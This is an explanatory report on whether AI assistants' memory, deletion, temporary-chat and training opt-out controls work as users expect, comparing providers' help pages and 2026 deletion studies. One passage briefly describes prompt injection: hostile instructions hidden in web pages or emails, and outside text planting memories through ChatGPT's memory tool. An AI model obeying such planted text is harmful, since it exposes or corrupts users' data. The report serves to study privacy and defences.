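# User Controls over AI Personalisation: Whether Preferences and Personal Data Settings Are Reliably Enforced

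## How an AI assistant remembers a user, and where the controls act

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot are chat programs built on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to reply to whatever text they receive. In their first years, these assistants kept no information from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT gained a memory feature in April 2024, and the other three have since added their own. An assistant may now bring up a user's job, diet or home town in a conversation where nobody has mentioned them. Using stored information about a particular person to shape replies is called personalisation.

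A personalisation control is any setting, button or instruction that lets a user govern what personal data an assistant remembers and uses, and how it acts on that data. People use these controls to state preferences, delete facts, switch memory off and keep their conversations out of the training of future models. Whether a control does what its user expects depends a good deal on where it acts, and understanding why requires knowing what "remembering" means in these systems.

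The language model inside an assistant keeps no record of the people who use it. OpenAI's developer guide describes each text request as "independent and stateless". A conversation seems to continue because software resends the earlier messages with each new one. OpenAI bills developers for those earlier messages as input each time, even when its own servers store the conversation. Claude works the same way, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that a developer can insert earlier "replies" that Claude never wrote and continue the conversation from there.

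Everything the model receives for one reply is its context. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) describes a consumer assistant's context as a combination of the company's system instructions, the current chat and any memories the system holds about the user. The context has a maximum size, so the system cannot include several years of chats and has to select what to include. Personalisation in today's products depends mostly on which text about a person gets into the context and what the model does with it.

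### From a message to a personalised answer

Take an invented user, Leila, who in March asks an assistant for a birthday menu and adds that she is allergic to sesame.

First, the company's servers log the conversation, including the assistant's reply, and it stays in Leila's chat history until she deletes it. If the reply begins "since you can't eat sesame, use olive oil in place of tahini", the log holds the fact twice. The reply is a derived copy, meaning a summary, reply or saved fact that the system produces from an earlier message and that still contains its information.

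Next, the system may extract the fact. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how ChatGPT does this, using chat records that 80 users had requested under European data-protection law and then donated. After the user's message, the model writes a short note and sends it to a tool named "bio", which stores the note and returns a confirmation. The stored note is a saved memory, a discrete fact about the user that the system keeps apart from the chat it came from. The model can save a note without Leila asking for it. A keyword search found an explicit request behind only 4% of the 2,050 notes in the sample. Claude also saves topics while the user chats. It leaves out health and other sensitive subjects unless the user opts in, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere,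 and you decide what's in it* illustrates the opt-in with a gluten allergy, so Leila's sesame allergy would fall under the same rule.

A newer method does not keep separate notes. OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming* describes a background process that reads many past conversations and writes a running account of the user, which it updates over time. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Leila's allergy might appear there as half a line in a passage about cooking. This is chat-history memory, which is information the system draws from past conversations, by search or by summary, without a separate item the user can see. ChatGPT does show users a summary page, but OpenAI warns that it leaves things out.

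In September Leila opens a new chat and asks for a quick lunch for four. The software now has to fetch whatever seems relevant. Claude can search past chats, and the search appears on screen. ChatGPT, at least in 2025, added much of its material to the context before the user asked anything. In *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, on Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found the saved memories, with timestamps, in a section of the system instructions. The developer Simon Willison recounted that the software also added a profile from past chats to the context of every new conversation.

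A stored fact can surface with little prompting from the user. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes asking ChatGPT for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume. The picture included a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", a town he had mentioned in other chats. When he later got ChatGPT to print its profile of him, the town was in it.

At the last step, the model reads the context and writes the answer. This is the only step where the allergy can change anything Leila sees. The model may drop the hummus from the menu, mention her allergy, or overlook the note and suggest tahini anyway.

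### Where each control acts

A stated preference acts at that last step. Leila can write "never suggest sesame" in her custom instructions, the standing directions that the software places in the model's input in every chat. This adds a line of text to the input, but whether the assistant avoids suggesting sesame depends on the model.

Telling the assistant not to mention something works much the same way, but the instruction the model receives has to name the subject to be avoided. OpenAI gives "don't bring up Stan again" as an example of a preference that its memory should honour. If Leila writes "stop bringing up my sesame allergy", the system holds one more sentence that mentions the allergy. ChatGPT also has a button for this. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, pressing it reduces later references but does not delete any source.

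Deletion acts on one store at a time. If Leila deletes the saved memory, the March chat remains, and at both OpenAI and Anthropic the saved memory can remain after she deletes the chat. OpenAI advises users who want to remove a fact to delete both the saved memory and the chat, then check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps for other copies.

When a user switches memory off, the system stops bringing stored information into the context and stops adding new memories, but past chats are not deleted. OpenAI cautions that ChatGPT may build new memories from those chats if the user turns memory on again. Anthropic lets users either pause memory, which keeps existing memories, or reset it, which erases them.

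A temporary chat keeps a single conversation out of memory, but it may still use existing memories. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes a personalised version, which can use them, and an unpersonalised one. The user has to choose between the two before the first message. Saving the chat afterwards turns it into an ordinary one.

Opting out of training controls whether the company may use logged conversations to train later models, and it doesn't affect the memory store. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes memory and training as separate settings. Leila could opt out of training and still hear about sesame every week, or switch memory off and still supply training data.

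### Controls that need the model's cooperation

Some of these controls are model-mediated, meaning they work only if the model complies, because the data or the instruction is in its context. An example is telling the assistant "stop bringing up my sesame allergy". Others are system-enforced, meaning ordinary software outside the model applies them, for instance by never retrieving the data. An unpersonalised temporary chat is system-enforced if it works as OpenAI describes. If nothing about Leila enters the context, the model can reveal her allergy only by a lucky guess, however a question is worded.

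Help pages mostly describe the effect of a setting without explaining how it works. A switch on a settings page could stop the system from retrieving stored information about the user, or it could add a line asking the model to ignore what it retrieves, and the user would see the same switch either way.

A model-mediated control fails some of the time, at a rate that may change with the phrasing of the request or the length of the chat. Engineers can estimate this rate but have difficulty showing that it is zero. A system-enforced control fails because of a bug or an overlooked copy of the data. It keeps failing in the same place until someone fixes it, but inspection can find this kind of fault.

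Many controls depend on both the model and conventional software. When Leila types "forget my allergy", the model has to interpret the request and call the right tool before any software deletes anything. A rule against storing health information has the same weakness, because something must first judge that "no tahini for me, thanks" concerns health. Dash and colleagues report that OpenAI's documentation describes ChatGPT as trained not to save sensitive information unprompted, which means the model makes that judgement.

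### Three things "it worked" can mean

Suppose a doctor tells Leila that she was never allergic. If she uses one of the controls, and the assistant does not mention the allergy when she asks for lunch ideas a week later, has the control worked?

The assistant may have stopped mentioning the allergy but still be using it, leaving hummus off the menu without explaining why. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing* gives a more serious example of the same problem. A user mentions a money worry in passing, and weeks later the assistant's career advice favours better-paid jobs without giving the reason. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says in the article that memory "definitely steers" results, "and we don't really know how much."

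The assistant may also have stopped using the fact while the company still holds it. OpenAI, for example, may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. The fact is gone from every store only in the remaining case. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for removing information from AI systems, makes nearly the same distinctions. It treats suppressing a response, deleting a record and keeping that record from influencing later actions as separate outcomes that each need their own evidence.

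The evidence becomes harder to get in that order. Leila can check for mentions by reading the replies. To detect use, she would have to compare many answers with those of a system that never had the fact, because replies vary from run to run. She can hardly tell from outside whether the system holds the fact. A data export helps a little (Anthropic's exports include all memory data), but it shows only what the company chooses to include.

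Users don't always want an assistant to remove more of what it remembers, either. Someone who is allergic to sesame may want the assistant to stop mentioning it but keep leaving it out of every recipe. A test that counted the missing hummus as a leak would penalise the assistant for doing what the user wanted.

### Facts that training has absorbed

Everything so far concerns text stored outside the model. Training instead adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A conversation in the training data slightly changes a great many of them, so the weights have no entry for Leila's allergy that software can find and erase, as a memory store does. *Memory Undone* (2026) describes the traces of training data as "entangled in billions of parameters".

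Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* for a strict standard, under which a model has unlearned data only if it is indistinguishable, exactly or within a stated tolerance, from a model trained from scratch without that data. They add that large models can rarely meet the exact version. Teaching a model to refuse a question, or filtering its output, changes what users see but does not meet either version. According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), current tests cannot ensure that forgotten data is unrecoverable.

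Providers therefore offer a control that affects only future training. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that refusing training use keeps a user's chats out of future training runs, but the data stays in runs already under way and in models that have finished training. Leila has no setting that would remove a trace of her remark about sesame from those models, though the practical harm may well be slight. Models memorise only some examples, and a trace in the weights, which all users share, would not by itself be tied to her account.

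### Three sources of strain

A control can pass an easy test and fail in use. Xu and colleagues build this into their definition of a successful removal. They write $V_{p,a,h}$ for the influence that the deleted information still has through a path $p$ (a chat log, say, or a summary), under a condition of access or attack $a$, at a time $h$ after the deletion. Removal passes only if

$$V_{p,a,h} \le \epsilon_p$$

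for every path, condition and time within the scope of the request, where $\epsilon_p$ is a tolerance that the testers fix in advance. The system must also stay useful and leave unrelated information alone. A path that nobody tested leaves the claim unsupported. Asking the assistant one polite question on the day after a deletion checks a single combination of the three.

Hostile prompts make the condition of access harder to meet. An attacker may word a request to get around a control, or hide instructions in a web page or email that the assistant will read. Model-mediated controls are more exposed because the attacker's text and the user's instruction are in the same context. Attackers can also plant memories. Rehberger reported in 2025 that outside text could still trigger ChatGPT's bio tool without the user's consent.

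Carry-over between chats gives the assistant more ways to recall a deleted fact. When the assistant uses Leila's allergy in the September lunch chat, it replies about sesame-free dressings, and a later summary may draw on that reply. Leila can then follow OpenAI's advice and delete both the saved memory and the March chat where she first shared the allergy, but the assistant could still recall it through the September chat.

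When a company replaces the model behind an assistant, Leila's stored facts and settings can stay the same, but the new model may follow her instruction "stop bringing up my sesame allergy" more or less strictly than the old one did. If the assistant's software never retrieves the allergy, the change of model does not affect that control, unless the company rewrites the software in the same release.

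## What providers' own documents say each setting does

The only official descriptions of most of these controls are on the companies' help pages. The companies describe the controls more candidly there than in the switch labels, and they revise the pages often. OpenAI had revised several of its pages within the two weeks before they were checked in October and November 2026.

### ChatGPT

As of late October 2026, OpenAI lists five sources ChatGPT's memory can draw on: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, connected apps such as Gmail, and files in the Library, which stores uploaded and generated documents. Users have to clear each one separately. If a user uploads a letter from an allergist, for example, deleting the chat does not delete a copy saved to the Library, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Disconnecting Gmail stops ChatGPT from reading any more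 of the user's email, but email information already used in chats stays there.

The "Don't mention this again" button clears none of the five. OpenAI says only that it "reduces" later references, which suggests that the button relies on the model to avoid the fact, since OpenAI could promise more if software kept the fact out of the context. OpenAI makes a firmer promise about deleting a saved memory, saying that ChatGPT will not use the item for personalisation again. However, ChatGPT can still get the fact from the March chat while it has access to past chats.

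Some ChatGPT accounts have two memory switches. "Reference saved memories" controls the individual notes ChatGPT saves, and "Reference chat history" controls what it gathers from old conversations. Turning off the first also turns off the second. Turning off only the second schedules the gathered information for deletion within 30 days but leaves saved memories and chats in place. A separate command, "Delete and turn off memory", erases the remembered information shown in the memory summary. OpenAI's wording is unclear on whether it also erases details the summary omits.

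Some ChatGPT answers come with Sources, a list of the chats, memories, files or emails that contributed. OpenAI warns that the list may leave out some of what shaped the reply. Leila can learn from Sources that ChatGPT used her allergy, but she can't conclude from an answer without Sources that ChatGPT ignored it.

The strictest setting is an unpersonalised temporary chat, in which ChatGPT uses no memory, custom instructions or plugins. Even then, OpenAI may use limited context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations to help ChatGPT respond more safely. Turning memory off does not disable this, so a past chat can affect a reply when every personalisation setting is off.

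### The same action on different assistants

Suppose Leila deletes the March chat and does nothing else. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that deleting a chat is the way to stop Gemini from personalising its answers with information from it, so this should be enough for anything she said only there. Microsoft gives the same advice for Copilot. With ChatGPT or Claude, a memory made from the chat can remain after the chat is deleted, so a user who moves from Gemini to Claude and keeps deleting only chats could leave that information in memory. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that a deleted chat leaves the user's history immediately and the company's back-end storage within 30 days.

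If Leila had asked Gemini to remember the allergy, the entry would stay in a separate list of saved information until she deleted it there. If she deleted an email that Gemini had read through a connected app, Google warns that Gemini's answers might not reflect the change until days later. Gemini also labels replies that drew on saved information, but Google cautions in *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* that the label sometimes appears by mistake.

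The private modes differ too. In an incognito chat, Claude neither uses memory nor adds to it, but according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* it can still read the user's profile preferences and custom styles. An unpersonalised temporary chat in ChatGPT drops custom instructions as well. A standing preference such as "never suggest sesame" would therefore still reach Claude in an incognito chat, but not ChatGPT in an unpersonalised temporary chat.

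Claude also lets users turn memory off for a single chat. Anthropic promises that nothing from such a chat goes into memory, but the chat stays in the history. Claude can still find it when searching past conversations, so a remark about sesame could come up again. Anthropic gives memory and search separate switches, though most users would probably call both remembering.

The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can switch Claude's memory off for everyone in it. This leaves the stored entries in place, but members can't view or delete theirs until the owner switches memory back on.

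The companies also treat sensitive facts differently. If a user opts in to storing health and similar topics but later withdraws, Claude deletes the sensitive items it has saved. It will not save some information even on request, such as government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status. Microsoft states that Copilot does not remember demographic or other sensitive data. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats for personalisation, and OpenAI warns that such information can appear in memory if the user shares it. Leila's allergy could therefore turn up in ChatGPT or Gemini without any opt-in, but it should not turn up in Copilot if Microsoft counts a food allergy as sensitive.

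Copilot users can switch personalisation off altogether. Microsoft says the consumer version will then "forget its memories of your conversations", although the conversations stay visible and the setting doesn't affect personalised advertising. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, switching off personalisation based on chat history deletes the inferences Copilot has drawn from old chats. Microsoft says Copilot restores them if the user turns the setting on again within 30 days.

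| Control | What it stops | What it leaves | Stated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "Don't mention this again" | Some later references | Every source of the fact | None given |
| OpenAI: delete a saved memory | Future use of that memory | Mentions in chats, files and connected apps | Logs for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI: delete a chat | Access to the chat from the account | Saved memories made from it; files saved separately | Within 30 days, with security and legal exceptions |
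| OpenAI: turn off "Reference chat history" | Use of past chats for personalisation | The chats and the saved memories | Up to 30 days for the gathered information |
| OpenAI: unpersonalised temporary chat | Use of memory and custom instructions; new memories | Limited safety context | Copy for up to 30 days |
| Google: delete a Gemini chat | Personalisation from that chat | Saved information; chats that reviewers have read | Up to three years for reviewed chats |
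| Google: turn off Keep Activity | Saving of future chats and their use in training | Saved information; data in other Google services | 72 hours |
| Anthropic: pause memory | Use of memory and new entries | Existing entries | None given |
| Anthropic: reset memory | All use of existing entries, by deleting them | Chat search, which has its own switch | None given |
| Anthropic: delete a chat | Access to the chat; its use in future training | Memory entries made from it | 30 days |
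| Anthropic: incognito chat | Use of memory, new entries and training | Profile preferences and styles | 30 days |
| Microsoft: turn off chat-history personalisation (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Use of inferences from past chats | Saved memories, which the user deletes separately | Reversible for 30 days |

### Refusing training use

OpenAI uses data from its Free, Plus and Pro plans for training unless the user turns data sharing off. Google's equivalent setting, Keep Activity, is on by default for all adults. Anthropic changed its policy in 2025 and required existing users to choose whether to allow training on their data. Its *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) set a deadline of 8 October, after which users had to make a selection to keep using Claude.

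Providers' training opt-outs differ in how they treat past chats. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises that its opt-out covers new conversations. Google's covers future chats, while old ones stay in the account until the user deletes them or they reach the default limit of 18 months. Anthropic says it will also exclude chats it has already stored from future training runs. For someone who shared personal information with an assistant for a year before finding the opt-out, this difference matters more than the default setting.

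Google's Keep Activity setting controls both whether Gemini saves chat history and whether chats can be used for training, so a user can't keep a history and refuse training. Turning it off also disconnects Gemini from Gmail, Google Calendar, Maps, Photos and YouTube. OpenAI also used to tie history and training together but has since separated them.

None of the opt-outs covers everything. ChatGPT's voice mode has its own training control, and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, has a separate one for the environments it works in. OpenAI may also train on personal-account sessions in Daybreak, its programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, even when the user has opted out. Google's settings don't control whether it anonymises chats and uses the resulting data to improve its services. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use conversations flagged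 by its automated safety systems to train the models that enforce its usage policy.

Retention periods depend on what has happened to a chat. Anthropic may keep chats for up to five years, in de-identified form, if the user allows training. If its systems flag a chat as a policy violation, the company can keep the text for two years and the safety scores for seven. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their account activity, because it has already disconnected those chats from the account. OpenAI makes a similar exception to its 30-day deletion promise for chats that it has de-identified. In both cases, the step that protects the user's identity also prevents them from deleting the chat, even though its contents can still identify someone.

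The claims about Copilot's training settings and Meta's assistant come from journalism. Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* describes two Copilot switches, one for conversations that is on by default and one for voice that is off by default. Turning them off excludes only future conversations and doesn't stop Microsoft from using chats for advertising. Engadget also reports that Meta gives its US users no way to refuse training. Since December 2025, Meta has also used chats with Meta AI to target ads, and US users cannot decline that either. People in the UK and the EU can object to training through a form.

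Engadget's guide makes a serious claim about Meta, but it has errors elsewhere. It says that opting out never affects old chats, which contradicts Anthropic's commitment, and that opting out shouldn't affect daily use, although Google itself lists connections that users lose. The claim about Meta is best treated as an unverified report until someone checks it against Meta's own terms.

### An earlier criticism, checked against the current pages

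Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reviewed most of the same companies' policies a year earlier in their position paper, *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* They argue that researchers concentrate on what models memorise from training data, while more pressing harms lie in how companies collect data and obtain consent, and in what the systems can infer or leak. They call the opt-outs "deliberately complex and often ineffective".

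The paper's strongest point, that a thumbs-up can override an opt-out, still holds. When a user rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years (the paper reported ten) and may train on it after removing the user's identity. At Google, feedback sent with Keep Activity off can include the previous 24 hours of chats, which reviewers may read. Someone who has opted out but gives a thumbs-down to a bad answer about their health therefore allows the provider to use that conversation. The paper's figures for flagged chats at Anthropic and reviewed chats at Google also match the providers' current pages.

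Some of Mireshghallah and Li's other criticisms now apply less. They wrote that Anthropic's users had no retroactive control over earlier conversations, but Anthropic's commitment on stored chats now gives users some, though it does not cover models that have finished training. Mireshghallah and Li also described users searching for the Gemini control among dozens of Google services, but Google now links to it from Gemini's settings menu. Their criticism of OpenAI was partly based on a court order that, at the time, required the company to keep deleted chats regardless of users' settings.

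The word "deliberately" is harder to assess, because a policy page is poor evidence of motive. Engadget estimates that finding the main switch takes about a minute per service, which doesn't look like obstruction. Learning what the switch leaves out takes much longer, because a ChatGPT user would have to know to look up feedback, voice, Codex and Daybreak, and then read about each one. So Mireshghallah and Li were right about completeness and still are, but their complaint about complexity now applies mainly to the exceptions.

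### What a help page is evidence of

Documents can also become outdated when the product changes, so a user who follows an official page carefully could still misunderstand a setting. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, which first announced temporary chats, said that they "won't use memory", and the page still said this in mid-August 2026. By 29 August, the technology site Notebookcheck had found a new menu that offered a personalised version of temporary chat. In early September, OpenAI's *Temporary Chats on the ChatGPT macOS app* still described a conversation that starts with a "blank slate". The consumer organisation Which? likewise tells readers that a temporary chat disables memory, which is now true of only one of the two options.

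Even a current page describes only what a company intends its software to do. Its admissions are more useful than its assurances because a company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product. Leila can therefore plan for OpenAI's warning that a saved memory may remain after the chat it came from is deleted. She has no way to check inside OpenAI's systems that a chat is deleted within 30 days, as the company promises. She could at least test whether deleted information still affects the answers she gets, by deleting the allergy everywhere OpenAI tells her to and then asking for lunch ideas many times in different words.

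## Deletion in principle and in the laboratory

When Leila deletes the March message about her sesame allergy, copies derived from it remain, such as the birthday menu and any later summary. In 2026, several research groups studied this problem by building small memory systems, planting facts in them, deleting the facts and then trying to recover them.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) starts from an eight-message conversation in which a user and a model alternate. The user's first message is "I live in Paris", and the model replies, "Got it. You're in Paris". A reader can still work out where the user lives from the model's later replies, messages 4 and 8. Searching for "Paris" and deleting messages 1 and 2 would therefore leave the location in the record. A reply can give away a city without naming it, for instance by naming its river.

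### How a message taints later replies

Ohrimenko defines complete deletion in terms of what the model received at each step. She writes $\mathrm{context}(m)$ for the set of messages in the model's context when it wrote reply $m$. An earlier message taints a later reply if it was in that reply's context, or if it tainted another reply that was. A tainted reply may contain nothing from the earlier message, but software cannot rely on this.

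The dependence set of a message, $\mathrm{Dep}(m)$, is the message itself plus every reply it taints:

$$\mathrm{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m' \in \mathrm{context}^{-1}(m)} \mathrm{Dep}(m')$$

Here $\mathrm{context}^{-1}(m)$ is the set of replies that had $m$ in their context. The size of the dependence set depends on how the software chooses each context. For the Paris conversation, three ways of choosing give these results:

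| | Only relevant messages | Last five messages | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context of reply 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Context of reply 4 | 1, 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Context of reply 6 | 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Context of reply 8 | 1, 7 | 3 to 7 | 1 to 7 |
| Dep(1) | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 |

When the software selects only relevant messages, replies 2, 4 and 8 have message 1 in their context. None of those replies goes into the context of another reply, so Dep(1) is messages 1, 2, 4 and 8. Reply 6 had only message 5 in its context, so it can stay.

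The last five messages form a sliding window, which might seem to forget by itself, since message 1 has dropped out by the time the model writes reply 8. When Ohrimenko ran the conversation on gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, reply 8 still revealed the location. Message 1 had been in the context of reply 4, and reply 4 was in the context of reply 8. A fact can keep passing from window to window in this way for as long as the replies touch on it. (Ohrimenko gives the window the same dependence set as the selective method, but by her own definition reply 6 belongs in it too, because its window still included message 1.)

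A running summary spreads a fact further. The model writes the summary from all the messages so far, and the software adds it to the context of every new reply. The dependence set of almost any old message therefore includes the summary and every reply that came after it. ChatGPT's background account of the user would have the same effect wherever the software adds it to a context. Even when the software resends only the latest exchange, as is common, each reply depends on the one before it, so deleting one message means deleting all the replies that follow.

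Ohrimenko counts a deletion as correct if the remaining history contains nothing from $\mathrm{Dep}(m)$ and still contains everything else. The second condition rules out wiping the whole history. A company can meet her definition without erasing the text, by marking a message so that the software never puts it into a context again.

### How much a complete deletion takes with it

The strict rule also removes replies that had the message in their context but didn't use it. If the allergy was in the context when Leila asked for help with a cover letter, the rule deletes the letter too. Ohrimenko thinks some applications need this strictness. For others, she suggests looser versions, such as following the trace for only one step or estimating which messages in the context most influenced a reply. She also proposes showing users the full list of messages to be deleted before deleting any.

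Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured the cost of the strict rule for memories that the model writes itself, such as summaries and extracted facts. They treat a memory as descending from everything in the model's context when the model wrote it. Suppose a memory has $f$ source messages, and users delete each message with probability $p$. The memory survives only if all its sources do, and the chance of that is about

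$$(1-p)^f$$

When a model summarises whole sessions and reads earlier summaries as it does so, a typical memory draws on more than 100 messages. With this design, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories. When the same model extracted facts from windows of four messages, the loss was 3.8%, close to the 3.9% predicted by the formula ($1 - 0.99^4$). The small windows also led to better answers in these tests. With either design, having the model rewrite the lost memories from the surviving messages restored the quality of its answers, and required one model call for each affected session or window.

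Deleting a message along with the memories derived from it can remove 73% of an assistant's memories, which is a large loss, but deleting only the message gave little protection. When Ameur and colleagues made only the forgotten message unreadable, an attacker with every stored file and the current keys still recovered 67 of 71 secrets from memories the model had derived. When they made those memories unreadable too, the attacker recovered none. When a much smaller model wrote the memories, the attacker recovered 22 of 35 secrets after only the message was made unreadable, probably because that model copied fewer details into them.

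The storage software can also make copies of deleted data. Ameur and colleagues read the code of mem0, an open-source memory program for AI systems, and found that its delete operation writes the deleted memory's text into a history table.

### A system that records each context

Deleting a dependence set requires a record of what was in the context of every past reply, which a plain chat log does not contain. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, sits between the user and the model and keeps this record. It consists of a language model with no memory of its own, a database of all past messages, and a provenance graph that records which earlier messages were in the context when the model produced each later one.

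When the user sends a message, DeLLM searches the database for past messages with a similar meaning. It converts each text into a list of 1,536 numbers and calculates how closely two lists match, with 1 as a perfect match. It gives the model at most five past messages, each scoring above 0.25. After the model replies, DeLLM stores the message and the reply, and draws an arrow in the graph from each message in the context to the reply. Because every context is short, the graph adds only a few numbers per message.

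To handle a deletion request, DeLLM finds the matching messages, follows the graph's arrows from them to every resulting reply, and removes the messages and replies from both the database and the graph. It doesn't store the request, because storing "Forget that I live in Paris" would put the city back into the record.

The narrow context limits how much a later deletion has to remove, but it can somewhat reduce accuracy. Ohrimenko tested this on questions about 100 long conversations between people. With gpt-4.1-nano, DeLLM answered 79% correctly, against 84% when the model received the whole conversation. With gpt-5-nano, a newer small model, the scores were 69% and 76%. On a longer set of facts about invented authors, DeLLM scored higher than the same model given the full history, with 89% against 68% for gpt-4.1-nano and 84% against 82% for gpt-5-nano. Ohrimenko suggests that the models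 performed better with a few relevant messages than with a long context.

### What happened when users asked the model to forget

Ohrimenko tested deletion on two sets of facts. She had a language model generate the first, Persona Facts, which describes 100 fictional people in ten first-person statements each. The user tells the system all ten statements, asks it to forget one, then asks one question about that fact and three about the other facts. The second set, TOFU, comes from research on removing training data and describes invented authors. The system had to forget 40 facts about two authors and keep 400 about 20 others. A separate language model judged whether each answer agreed with the correct one.

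DeLLM's main competitor was a system that carried the whole conversation forward, with an instruction to remove whatever the user asked it to. Forgetting therefore depended on the model following that instruction. Ohrimenko also tested a model with no memory, to find out how many questions it could answer without receiving the facts.

| Test and model | No memory | Whole conversation, before and after the request | DeLLM, before and after the request |
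|---|---|---|---|
| Persona Facts, gpt-4.1-nano | 1% | 100%, then 96% | 100%, then 2.5% |
| Persona Facts, gpt-5-nano | 1.7% | 100%, then 98.5% | 100%, then 2.5% |
| TOFU, gpt-4.1-nano | 32.5% | 75%, then 70% | 95%, then 27.5% |
| TOFU, gpt-5-nano | 35% | 89%, then 95% | 92.5%, then 37.5% |

The figures are the share of correct answers about facts the user asked the model to forget, so a low second number is good. On Persona Facts, the requests barely affected the model's answers. On TOFU, gpt-5-nano answered more questions correctly after the requests than before them. Ohrimenko attributes this to each deletion request repeating the fact, which places it closer to the later question. Leila's instruction to stop bringing up her allergy has the same problem, because it mentions the allergy again.

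Both models are the smallest in their families, and a larger model might follow such requests more often. Ohrimenko saw the same kind of failure in the commercial assistants she tried in August 2026, though only in single examples. She also asked her questions plainly, so the DeLLM results don't show what a determined attacker might recover.

### Why the tests need a never-told baseline

DeLLM's 37.5% on TOFU after deletion is close to the 35% that the same model scored with no memory at all, so it does not suggest that the deletion failed. The 35% is the never-told baseline, which is how often a system that never received a fact states it correctly by guessing. The gap of 2.5 points amounts to one question out of 40. (Ohrimenko puts the gap at no more than 1.5 points in her text, but her table has 37.5% against 35%.) She also checked the database by hand and found nothing left in it that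 contained the answers.

With gpt-4.1-nano, DeLLM scored 27.5% after deletion, five points below the baseline. The baseline system never received the facts, so DeLLM could score lower only by chance. The gap gives an idea of how much chance can move a score based on 40 questions.

Post-deletion leakage is the share of test questions that still bring out a fact after the user has deleted it. How to interpret it depends on how easy the fact is to guess. Someone guessing at random would answer "Does Leila eat sesame?" correctly half the time but would almost never get a five-digit door code right. A leakage of 40% would therefore be alarming for door codes but might mean nothing for yes-or-no questions about food.

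Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, compared two copies of a memory system for each of 200 invented profiles. One copy received a secret code, wrote a summary of its records and then deleted the original message. The other, the baseline, received a neutral message and went through the same steps. They then asked each copy one plain question, "What is my...?", followed by the name of the secret. The copy that had deleted the code stated it in 68% of cases, and the copy that had never received it did so in none. In a second batch, with kinds of secrets and wordings held back from the first, the figures were 64% and none.

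The 68% is an average over very different cases. The system recovered the code in 48 of 50 profiles when one message had stated it outright, but in none of 50 when the original messages had spread its parts over separate records. Saleh and colleagues also did not test a system that had received the code and kept it, so they have no equivalent of Ohrimenko's "before" scores. Their result establishes that the code came from the deleted message, but not what share of the system's ability to recall the code the deletion removed.

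Scoring can also go wrong, in one case making deletion look perfect. Saleh and colleagues at first asked two models, Mistral and Phi-3, to answer in one format while the scoring program looked for another, and the official result was zero recovery. In a later test with the same mismatch, they kept the full replies and found the secret code in 77 of 104 from Mistral and 78 of 104 from Phi-3. Ohrimenko met a milder version of this problem when she scored answers by how many words they shared with the reference answer. A correct name and an admission of not knowing it both received 0.17, so she relied on the model judge instead.

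### Finding copies by their meaning

Software without a provenance graph could look for copies by meaning and delete every message that resembles the one the user wants gone. Ohrimenko tried this on 20 of the fictional people. The tester sets a similarity threshold, and the software deletes every message that scores above it, so a lower threshold deletes more. (Her text has this the wrong way round at one point, although her figures are consistent.)

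At a threshold of 0.2, the model still answered 9% of the questions about the forgotten facts, and its accuracy on the facts it was meant to keep fell from 100% to 86%. A threshold of 0.1 matched DeLLM's deletion rate but reduced accuracy on the kept facts to 25.8%. With DeLLM, accuracy on the kept facts was 100% after deletion for all 100 people, and on TOFU it rose by six points with the older model and nine with the newer.

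The right threshold also changes with the material. At a threshold of 0.8, the model still answered about 80% of the questions about forgotten facts in the fictional profiles and 40% in the long conversations between people. At 0.4, it answered about 50% and 18%. A model with no memory answered 13% in the long conversations. A threshold that worked in a company's tests could therefore miss half the copies in a different kind of chat.

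Ohrimenko's test of kept facts somewhat favours DeLLM, however. Arrows in the graph lead only to the model's replies, so DeLLM deletes a user's message only if it matches the request. The questions about kept facts all concerned things the user had stated. DeLLM may delete replies the user wanted to keep, and Ohrimenko did not measure how many it deleted. Leila would keep everything she told the assistant about her family and her job, but she might lose the lunch plan for four that she wanted to use again.

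Software also cannot build the graph afterwards from old chats. In the conversations between people, nobody had recorded what was in the context of each message, so Ohrimenko could not apply DeLLM's tracing to them and had to use deletion by meaning instead. A company that introduced such a graph today would have the same problem with its users' existing chats, unless it had recorded the contexts.

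### Deleting the message and leaving the summary

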